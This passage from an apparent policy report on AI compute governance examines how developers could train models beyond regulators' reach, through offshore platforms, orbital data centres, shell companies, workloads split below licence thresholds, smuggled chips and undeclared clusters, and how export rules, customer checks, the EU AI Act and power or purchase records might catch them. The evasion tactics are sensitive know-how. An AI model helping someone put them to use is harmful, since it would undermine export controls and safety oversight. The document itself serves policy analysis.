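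This gives Washington influence over a country where it has no power to inspect buildings. The day after the blacklisting, Malaysia said it would advise data centres not to host the listed companies, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (Malaysiakini, 2026) reports that one landlord, DayOne, had dropped Speedmatrix by 3 December. Malaysia was also considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (AsiaOne, 2026). A developer that signs a lease in a permissive country may face stricter rules before the lease ends.

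### Do AI rules drive developers away?

Nobody seems to have counted how often developers relocate because of AI regulation. The Southeast Asian leases are the clearest case of a compute rule moving work across borders, but those developers moved work because export controls denied them chips at home. The leases are therefore weak evidence about whether a developer would leave to avoid safety tests or reporting duties.

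Manus, a company that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. American limits on investment in Chinese AI and on chip sales gave it a strong reason to move. The company still faced Chinese oversight afterward, and China's commerce ministry announced a review in January 2026 when Meta tried to buy it.

Companies have more often withheld a product from a market than moved to another country. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming image-processing Llama models in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. The licence for Llama 3.2 then denied those models to companies based in the EU, although Europeans could still use products others built with them. Apple delayed several AI features in the EU the same year, blaming competition law, and released most of them there in April 2025. Meta's main dispute was over using Europeans' personal data for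 training. Neither case is good evidence about the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025.

The AI Act itself gives developers little reason to move their chips. It applies to any model sold in the EU, so an American company can't avoid it by training in Malaysia.

Companies would have more reason to relocate if a country restricted training within its borders, for example by capping the size of training runs. A company facing a long delay might then accept higher costs abroad. Existing rules mostly require disclosure and safety measures, so the small number of known relocations does not show how companies would respond to a cap.

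### HavenCo, a data haven at sea

In 2000 a group of internet entrepreneurs tried to host data beyond the reach of every country. Their company, HavenCo, put servers on Sealand, a wartime anti-aircraft platform about 12 kilometres off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former British army major, had occupied the platform and declared it independent in 1967. HavenCo promised to protect customers' data from governments and lawsuits, and banned only a few uses, such as spam, hacking and child sexual abuse material.

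Sealand's independence was doubtful. In 1968 an English court declined to try Bates over a shooting there because the platform stood outside British waters, which then extended three nautical miles. But Britain extended them to 12 in 1987, and no country has formally recognised Sealand as a state.

HavenCo failed on its own, so Britain never had to raid the platform. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann describes this failure in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012). The company attracted only about a dozen customers, most of them gambling sites, which could already operate lawfully from several Caribbean countries with better connections. Its internet connection was poor, and at times it depended on a satellite link carrying 128 kilobits a second. Food, fuel and spare parts came by boat, and payments had to pass through banks in other countries.

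HavenCo then fell out with the Bates family, who took over the business. The family had refused to host a film-streaming service that one founder, Ryan Lackey, wanted to bring in, and Lackey had no independent court in which to enforce his agreement with them. Grimmelmann argues that this was a basic flaw in the plan, since a host in a place without outside law has no legal protection from whoever controls that place.

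An AI developer would need only some of the same outside help. A private training run has no public customers and sends little data over the internet once the training data has arrived. HavenCo's satellite link would have taken about a year to transmit a 500 GB model, while a modern link of 200 megabits a second would take under six hours. Power is the harder problem. A 4-megawatt cluster running on diesel would burn roughly 26,000 litres a day, and the tankers delivering the fuel would be easy to follow. The developer would also have to get the chips there, and American chips remain subject to export controls at sea.

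### Special zones

A special economic zone offers lower taxes or lighter rules in part of a country. In January 2025, Malaysia and Singapore agreed to create one in Johor, where some companies, including suppliers to the AI industry, can pay a 5% corporate tax rate for up to 15 years. Malaysian police and customs officers keep their powers there, so a data centre in the zone has lower costs but is still subject to Malaysian law.

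In April 2025, Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let some data centres on Saudi soil operate under another country's law if both governments agreed. A foreign state could use this to keep control of its own data, much as it does with papers in an embassy. The arrangement would be a haven from oversight only if Saudi Arabia accepted a partner with looser rules, and Saudi officials would still control the power supply and the roads.

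Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, shows that such a promise may be worth little after a change of government. Its companies can choose among different countries' regulations. But in 2022 Honduras repealed the law that created the zone, and in 2024 the country's supreme court ruled such zones unconstitutional. Próspera's investors have responded with an arbitration claim for nearly $11 billion. Whether or not they win, few developers would build a large cluster in a place that might lose its legal status during construction.

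### Ships and platforms

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea leaves few gaps for a floating data centre. Within 12 nautical miles of the shore, the coastal state's law applies. Out to 200 nautical miles, that state has exclusive jurisdiction over artificial islands and can regulate other installations used for economic purposes. On the high seas, a ship is under the jurisdiction of the country whose flag it flies, and a ship with no flag loses most of its protection against boarding.

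A developer that moved its AI work onto a ship could register the ship in a permissive country, just as it could a shell company. Many shipowners already register in Panama or Liberia. The country of registration could still let another country's navy board the ship, and the ship would eventually have to enter a port for fuel or repairs, where local authorities could detain it.

Current offshore data centre projects stay close to land because they need its power and cables. In 2025, the Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and the energy firm Kinetics announced a plan to convert a ship into a floating data centre of 20 to 73 megawatts and begin operating it in 2027. That would be enough power for a large training run, but the ship would be moored in a port and subject to the laws that apply there. Chinese companies have placed data centres on the seabed off Hainan and Shanghai, in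 Chinese waters.

The best-known proposal to avoid AI rules at sea was a work of art by Sterling Crispin. In October 2023, soon after President Biden's executive order on AI, his fictional company Del Complex announced a barge in international waters with 10,000 H100s, and some people online took the announcement seriously.

### Data centres in orbit

Companies have begun testing AI chips in space, where some orbits get almost constant sunlight and data centres don't need approval from local planning boards. The American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100 in November 2025. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites with its own chips by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres.

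A training cluster in orbit would be hard to build and to hide. The solar arrays on the International Space Station generate roughly 100 kilowatts, and 3,200 H100s would need about 40 times as much power, plus large radiators to shed the heat. Other countries also track objects of that size from the ground.

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a country must authorise and continually supervise what its companies do in space, and the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. An operator also needs a launch, radio frequencies and ground stations, and each normally requires a government's permission. An American company that runs computers in orbit is therefore at least as exposed to American orders as one that runs them in Malaysia.

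A permissive country could in principle register the satellites and then decline to supervise them. This would break the treaty, but no international body could force the country to comply. Other governments could refuse to let the operator use their launch sites and ground stations. If the satellites were already in orbit and used a friendly country's ground station, inspectors would have no building to search and no practical way to examine the chips.

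## Rules that follow the chip, the customer or the product across borders

A government can still regulate work that has moved abroad if the developer needs something the government controls. The United States uses its control over American chips, and it has proposed making cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The European Union sets conditions for selling AI models to Europeans.

A hypothetical customer shows how far each of these methods reaches. A developer headquartered in China sets up a shell company in Britain, whose British director knows little about the business. The shell rents 700 H100s from each of three unrelated providers: an American cloud company with a data centre in Japan, an independent company in Malaysia, and a small operator in a permissive country. If the developer can get all three sites to work on one model, the 2,100 chips will reach the EU's threshold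 of 10^25 FLOP in about 138 days.

### When remote access needs a licence

BIS long treated cloud computing as outside its export rules. It said so in advisory opinions in 2009 and 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's guide to the new rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This is why ByteDance could use chips in Malaysia that Nvidia could not ship to China.

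BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which applies at once and is open to public comment afterwards. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or moves them between or within foreign countries, now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply a large amount of computing power to a company from China or another restricted country. BIS will decide applications case by case.

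The rule still regulates the chips, not the rental, but it can apply to chips already abroad because American export law counts a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer. If a Malaysian data centre bought its chips for local customers and later takes on a large Chinese customer, the data centre itself needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this applies even if the current owner had no part in the original export.

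American export law defines "knowledge" broadly. A company has it if it is aware of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to ask. BIS also expects chip sellers and data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. But a provider that investigates seriously and believes a convincing lie probably doesn't have knowledge in this sense.

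### How much compute is significant?

The licence requirement begins above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. For an H100:

- 989.5 trillion operations × 16 bits ≈ 15,832 TPP
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

That many H100s need about one megawatt before cooling and networking. The clusters discussed so far compare with the limit as follows, taking a B200's TPP as 36,000:

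| Cluster | Total TPP | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One server with eight H100s | 0.13 million | 1% |
| One of the shell company's leases (700 H100s) | 11.1 million | 92% |
| The 90-day cluster for 10^25 FLOP (3,200 H100s) | 51 million | 4 times |
| ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster (36,000 B200s) | 1,300 million | 108 times |

The rule limits how much capacity a customer can use, but not for how long. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s, stay below the limit and still reach 10^25 FLOP in just over a year. At that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years, by which time the model would be out of date. The rule is therefore a serious obstacle to frontier training, a weak one to training smaller models, and no obstacle to running an open-weight model on one server.

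### Which customers the rule covers

The rule applies to customers that are headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is. There are more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Since 2023 BIS has used the same test for sales of the chips themselves.

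A Chinese company cannot avoid the test by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also covers computing power supplied indirectly, or "to or for" a restricted company. A provider that rents to the British shell company is therefore legally supplying the Chinese developer behind it, and the shell helps the developer only if the provider fails to discover the connection.

A company that has really left China is a harder case. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. A company that did the same and had no Chinese parent would seem to fall outside the test, even if many of its staff and investors were still Chinese. BIS could widen the test to cover such ties, but the wider test would affect many companies that Beijing doesn't control.

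The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see in online shops and on social media. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is valuable to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations. But the same chips can train a recommender one week and a language model the next, and a provider that does not inspect its customer's work may have to take the customer's word for which one the chips are training.

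Data centres that were already supplying restricted customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Under the rule, those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions". This is a strong threat to a company that wants to keep buying new Nvidia chips every year or two, but a much weaker one to a company that already has all the chips it needs and plans to run them until they wear out.

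### Licences for five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high in these countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add others.

Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt as long as BIS receives reports on the shipments, which Stan says must be monthly. An American cloud company could therefore expand in Johor without a licence, while a local competitor such as Aolani would have to apply for one. The American company would still need a licence to serve a Chinese customer above the TPP limit.

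In the rule, Commerce also says it will consider import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion. It may blacklist the foreign companies and people involved or temporarily ban exports to them. These threats should matter to Malaysia, which responded within a day when Washington blacklisted Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. A country that exports little to the United States and has few data centres has less to lose.

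### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The new rule formally rescinds the more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration published in January 2025. That rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* describes a system of country tiers, programmes for approved buyers, and export controls on models above an adjustable compute threshold. According to an account on the legal site JD Supra, some shipments also needed a certification covering cloud access. For shipments above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certification before the first export.

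BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but did not remove it for another 18 months. The rule had absorbed the 2023 licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent, so exporters asked whether BIS had stopped enforcing that too. BIS answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May, that the requirement had applied all along. Until then, a seller that supplied a Chinese subsidiary in Southeast Asia could plausibly have claimed to misunderstand the law.

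### The three leases under the chip rule

Each of the shell company's leases is just below 12 million TPP, so none needs a licence by itself, but together they total 33 million. The rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

To train one model across the three sites, the developer would have to connect them closely, and the connected sites might well fit that description. But it is uncertain whether BIS would treat the data centres as linked, because the developer would have connected them and the three providers might not know about one another. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of adding up sites important enough for companies to comment on.

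Even if the sites count as linked, a provider needs a licence only if it knows enough. The American cloud company has a lot to lose, so it will probably ask who owns the shell and whether it is renting chips elsewhere. The director can lie, but there are warning signs: the shell is a new company with no visible product, it spends about $1.4 million a month, and its servers constantly exchange data with two other data centres.

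The Malaysian company can see the same signs. If it needs new chips to fill the order, it also has to apply for a licence, which gives BIS a chance to ask about its customers. If the chips are already installed, it does not have to apply, and the outcome depends on how carefully the company checks.

The small operator in the permissive country may not care. American law applies to its chips, but American officials cannot inspect its building without the host country's consent. They can make it harder for the operator to buy more chips, but only if they learn about the lease and can prove that the operator knew, or avoided knowing, who the customer was. If the operator doesn't care and has enough chips, the developer could rent all 2,100 from it and would not need the other two operators.

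### Objections to the American rule

One industry complaint is that companies will stop lawful business because they are unsure what the rule allows, and there is some early evidence of this. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cites a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia had asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop shipping the servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly warned buyers in the region that existing orders will not arrive, and banks have paused lending for related projects.

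SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That figure combines results the government wanted, such as a cancelled lease for a Chinese developer, with harmful side effects, such as a delay to a Malaysian hospital's servers. Some of the delays may also end once BIS starts issuing licences, so a count made within three weeks of the rule is weak evidence of its lasting effect.

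Lawyers also complain that data centre operators signed leases with Chinese customers when BIS had published opinions that remote access was not an export. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's current statements about the legal status of those leases "contestable". The 90-day period and case-by-case licences soften the change for companies that come forward, but they don't settle whether an operator broke the law before November. Some operators may therefore be reluctant to apply.

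The rule's origin may make these problems worse. BIS says in its announcement (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan that this was unprecedented in their experience. Commerce also skipped the usual public comment period, under a 2018 law that allows this for export controls. A long consultation would have given Chinese developers time to fill overseas data centres before the rule took effect. But BIS must now enforce details it did not draft, and it will hear from the affected companies only after they have had to comply.

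A more basic objection is that the rule will push Chinese developers towards chips made at home. Nvidia has long argued that export controls give Huawei a protected market. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to do more of their training in China and run finished models overseas. But Huawei accounted for only about 6% of AI chips in 2025, so domestic production could not quickly replace clusters as large as ByteDance's. The rule may therefore slow Chinese developers for a few years while giving them a stronger reason to stop depending on American chips. Which effect matters more depends on how fast China can expand chip production.

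China may also retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### Identifying the cloud customer

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud infrastructure companies, and foreign resellers of their services, to determine which customers are foreign and verify their identities. They would have to record each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, contact details and IP addresses. They would also have to identify the customer's beneficial owners, meaning the people who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25% of it.

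The proposal also called for providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks. It would let Commerce order providers to restrict accounts held by a particular person, or accounts from a whole country that had become a base for attackers.

Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version. The proposal relied on two executive orders. President Trump revoked one of them, Executive Order 14110, in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the reports on AI training. The revocation did not affect the other order, which Trump signed in January 2021 and which calls for the identity checks.

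i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, argued that Commerce should rethink the proposal before adopting anything. It objected that the definition of the services covered had no "coherent and rational scope", that companies could not tell what an adequate "risk-based" check would involve, and that the proposal ignored who in the market actually has information about customers.

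The last point is serious, because hosting companies have supplied MaxiDed's customers without knowing it. Commerce could reply that resellers will collect the information only if their suppliers demand it. A supplier can require this by contract, but it still has to trust the reseller's records or pay somebody to audit them.

### A narrower design for AI

Heim and colleagues propose a narrower design in *Governing Through the Cloud* that addresses much of the objection to the 2024 proposal's scope. The 2024 proposal would have required an identity check even for a foreign customer renting a very cheap virtual server. Their design would focus on customers who use enough compute to train a frontier model, so most cloud customers would notice no change.

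A provider would keep records, check customers' reports, cut off violators, and secure its customers' models and data against theft. It could check the reports against billing data and the pattern of traffic between machines. Training and inference tend to produce different traffic patterns, although a customer could alter them to disguise its work.

Under the narrower scope, an eight-chip server running an open-weight model for a criminal group would be far too small to attract attention. The broader 2024 proposal might at least have produced a name and a payment record. A government worried about both frontier training and cybercrime probably needs simple checks for ordinary servers and thorough ones for large clusters.

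### The three leases under customer checks

The 2024 proposal would require the American cloud company to identify the shell company's beneficial owners. Britain now requires company directors and major owners to verify their identities, so the cloud company could confirm that the director is a real person. But the company register would not show that the director is taking instructions from somebody in China. To detect that, the cloud company would have to notice that the money comes from elsewhere, or that the engineers who log in have no apparent connection to the British company.

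The proposal would not apply to the other two leases, because it covers only American providers and their foreign resellers, and neither the Malaysian company nor the small operator belongs to either group. It would apply to the Malaysian company if that company resold an American company's servers.

Suppose instead that all three countries adopted the design by Heim and colleagues. Each provider would estimate the shell's computation from its bills:

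- 700 chips × 10^15 operations a second × 40% utilisation = 2.8 × 10^17 operations a second
- 2.8 × 10^17 × 138 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

If providers had to report only customers above 10^25 FLOP, none of the three would report this one. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover all three leases, and a regulator that received all the reports could add them up under the shell's name. If the developer set up a separate shell for each lease, the regulator could do this only if the providers had correctly identified the owner behind all of them.

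American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a transaction to avoid the report is itself a crime. A similar ban on splitting AI workloads would let prosecutors charge anyone they caught doing it. It would not help them detect the splitting, and it would have little effect on a developer whose own government declined to cooperate.

Oversight also depends on the provider reporting honestly. A bank that hides a customer can lose its licence and its access to other banks. The small operator has no comparable licence. It could report that the shell company rented 70 chips instead of 700, and nobody outside the building could easily check.

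### The gap inside the United States

The strictest American rules on customer checks now apply to foreign data centres. Under the November rule, they must investigate their customers as a condition of having the chips. Since January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has also made customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access a condition of some licences to sell chips to buyers in China.

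Selling chips to a data centre in Virginia is not an export, so the November rule does not apply, and the 2024 proposal would have been the main source of identity checks there. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. American authorities could inspect such a site or order it to shut down, which they cannot do in Malaysia, but they would first need to know who was using it and have a legal reason to act.

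The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would help fill this gap. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind BIS's powers, to let Commerce control remote access to chips as it controls exports. The House passed the bill in January 2026. In early December, Nanos and colleagues still listed it as forthcoming legislation.

The bill would also strengthen the legal basis for the November rule. BIS currently has to argue that a data centre "transfers" its chips when it starts serving a new kind of customer, even though the chips don't move. The bill would give BIS explicit authority over remote access, so it would no longer need that argument. But the bill would not impose any checks by itself. Commerce would still have to decide which customers need a licence, and it could choose not to cover American data centres if it feared driving their business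 abroad.

For the hypothetical customer, the law would matter most if one of the three leases were in the United States. It would add little against the small operator, because Commerce would have clearer authority over the operator's service but no better way to find the lease or enter the building.

### Selling the model in the European Union

The EU AI Act also covers developers based outside the Union if they supply models to customers there. These developers must normally appoint a representative in the Union before they start selling, which gives officials somebody to contact. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from this duty unless their models pose systemic risk.

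The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model through an API or its source code, or appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It can require the provider to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's sale, or order the provider to withdraw or recall it. It can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

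If the invented developer sells its model to Europeans, splitting the training across three leases doesn't help it, because the Act counts all the computation used to train the model. The shell company doesn't help either, because the duties fall on whoever puts the model on the market. Once the model passes 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

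The Commission needs an accurate figure for training compute from the developer, though it doesn't have to trust the hosting companies. Suppose the model has 200 billion parameters. At six operations per parameter for each token, training reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 8.3 trillion tokens. An evaluator with full access to the model can count its parameters but cannot easily tell whether the developer trained it on 8 trillion tokens or 9 trillion. The three providers' records could show which, but all three are outside the Union, so the Commission would need their cooperation or that of their governments.

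When compute figures are in doubt, the Act lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. A developer that understates its compute may therefore gain nothing if its model performs like the models its competitors have declared.

The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €10 billion, that is €300 million. For a start-up with revenue of €50 million, 3% is only €1.5 million, so the maximum is €15 million, which is of the same order as the $19 million cost of the training run. If the start-up has no assets in Europe, the Commission may never collect, and losing access to European customers would be the more credible punishment.

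Some companies have responded to European regulation by keeping products out of the EU, as Meta did with its image-processing Llama models. This shows that the EU does control its market, but Europeans may lose useful products as a result. Defenders of the Act can reply that most large developers want European revenue and prefer to build one version of a model for every market, so safety work done to comply with EU rules may also protect people elsewhere. That argument is weaker when a developer can sell a less restricted version outside Europe at little extra cost.

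### A model that never reaches the market

The Act contains a partial remedy for models that enter Europe indirectly. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU when releasing a model, a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans becomes responsible as the model's provider. The Commission can then pursue a company within its reach. But that company may have only the downloaded parameters and be unable to say how the original developer trained them.

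These rules generally do not apply to a developer that keeps its model for its own use. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, as well as AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A company's internal use of its own model can still fall under the Act if the model is essential to a service it provides to others or affects people's rights. A developer working privately for a foreign intelligence agency would be unlikely to report either condition to the Commission.

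Suppose the invented developer finishes its training run, moves the model to the small operator's servers and uses it only to look for weaknesses in foreign computer networks. The developer has no European customers to lose and no representative in Brussels. If it attacks a European hospital, the police can investigate under ordinary criminal law, but they will be looking for the attacker and may never learn which model it used or where the model was trained.

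## Smuggled chips, undeclared data centres and divided workloads

A developer that keeps its model private and works in a permissive country can ignore most of these rules as long as nobody finds out. Regulators can lose track of compute when smugglers divert chips from their declared destination, an operator does not report a data centre, or a developer splits a training run into parts too small to attract attention.

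### How many chips have smugglers moved?

The best current estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would fill about 200 clusters of 3,200 chips. The paper estimated the trade from both ends.

On the export side, the researchers collected indictments and news investigations that together allege nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. They lowered this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. Their median estimate was about 530,000.

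The estimate for the Chinese end, about 700,000 chips, comes from multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise, and reporters found between 70 and 100 of them in 2024. Their sales are much harder to estimate, so the model uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year per dealer.

The export-end estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling investigators detect. The central assumption is about 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Suppose that 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China:

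- If investigators detect 80% of smuggling, the total is 130,000 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 160,000.
- If they detect 25%, it is 130,000 ÷ 0.25 = 520,000.
- If they detect 10%, it is 130,000 ÷ 0.10 = 1.3 million.

Epoch AI admits that the evidence is not enough to determine which rate is right. Other estimates are similar but not independent. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built on a 2024 estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch's calculation for dealers follows the think tank's model.

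Trade statistics are a better check because they come from different records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI finds this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But two countries' customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, such as differences in how they treat goods in transit.

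None of these figures measures how many secret data centres exist. A Chinese company with smuggled chips has deceived the American authorities, but it may be running the chips in an ordinary building that its own government knows about.

### The prosecutions

In the largest American case, prosecutors in New York charged several people in March 2026 with diverting Supermicro servers to China. According to Epoch AI, the indictment covers $2.5 billion of servers sold to a front company. It states that $510 million worth reached China, and other passages suggest prosecutors believe at least half of the total did. Prosecutors also allege that the front company could not have stored or used most of what it ordered.

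*5G CATS* (2026), a paper proposing a way to track chips, describes two smaller cases in California. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with shipping Nvidia GPUs for almost three years through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. On 1 October 2026, authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through the same two countries with false paperwork.

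Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations. The case of the company Hao Global is firmer because a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China.

Investigators used shipping and payment records to reconstruct the Californian exports months or years after the chips had left. A cluster of 3,200 chips can reach the EU's threshold in 90 days, so a prosecution this slow may break up a smuggling network but will rarely stop a particular training run.

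### What happened at Megaspeed?

The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or may have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia had not seen. Epoch's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

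American officials gave their own account on 16 November 2026. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that officials made an in-person check in Singapore with local police in June 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Singapore's police found no offence, but they warned Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, and barred her from re-entering the country. Investigations in Singapore continue.

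On 8 December, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei Shao, who heads a Chinese electronics company, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that he and two men charged in March conspired to divert servers, partly "on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers". Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants.

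Megaspeed said in November that it was investigating its export practices and welcomed appropriate scrutiny, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the company has also announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs. An audit could settle much of the dispute over the 50,000 chips, but only if an outsider matches serial numbers at every site against Nvidia's sales records. If the chips are missing, investigators would still have to trace them.

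### How much power would a hidden cluster use?

Suppose 3,200 diverted chips end up in one building that nobody has declared. An eight-chip H100 server has a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts, and an efficient building adds about 10% for cooling and other equipment:

- 10.2 kW ÷ 8 ≈ 1.3 kW per chip
- 1.3 kW × 1.1 ≈ 1.4 kW per chip with overheads
- 1.4 kW × 3,200 ≈ 4,500 kW, or 4.5 megawatts

In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) assumes that the servers draw less than their rated power but that cooling adds 60%. This gives about 1.6 kilowatts per chip and just over 5 megawatts for the cluster. Either way, the building uses roughly as much electricity as 4,000 American homes.

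The figure will fall as chips improve. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the computation a chip performs per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a cluster of the same speed built two years later would need less than 2 megawatts, so a monitor that looks only for large power loads will miss more clusters each year.

### What could give the site away?

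*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well different kinds of evidence work as a site gets smaller. The table combines these findings with Parshall's estimate that every 16 chips need about one hands-on repair a year, and uses the H100's release price.

| Evidence | 100 chips (0.14 MW) | 3,000 chips (4.2 MW) | 100,000 chips (140 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or hotel's | Construction and cooling plant hard to miss on open land |
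| Electricity records | One of millions of similar business customers | A large, steady load, but some factories look the same | As much power as a big industrial plant |
| Heat | Similar to a normal commercial building | High for the building's size | Very high unless water or rock absorbs it |
| Purchases | $3.4 million of chips | $102 million of chips, plus cooling and electrical equipment | $3.4 billion of chips, plus equipment from many suppliers |
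| Informants | About 6 repairs a year, so few people need to know | About 190 repairs a year | About 6,000 repairs a year and a large building crew |

Satellite detection works well only for the largest data centres. In one test cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, an image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are a small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods, but a 4.5-megawatt cluster could easily escape notice.

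Researchers who rely on public sources also depend on what companies and governments disclose. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search that begins with news, satellite images and earlier research, then looks for permits and company documents. Such a search is harder in a secretive country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that its database captured only 10% to 20% of an outside estimate of China's total AI computing performance.

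Purchases leave better evidence at this size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests finding hidden data centres through the records of companies that supply the many specialised components they need besides chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Most of the rest probably belong to smaller companies that investigators could identify, but Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might remain unaccounted for. That is enough for more than 300 clusters of 3,200 chips, so purchase records cannot rule out a cluster of that size.

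Hiding a very large site is harder but not impossible. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an undersea facility with the computing power of 100,000 H100s is technically feasible under demanding conditions. Satellites would have a good chance of detecting its construction. Once it was running, heat would reveal it only in very shallow or calm water, though outsiders might notice the maintenance. A state might not need the public grid to run such a site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much electricity.

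### What are the odds of finding one?

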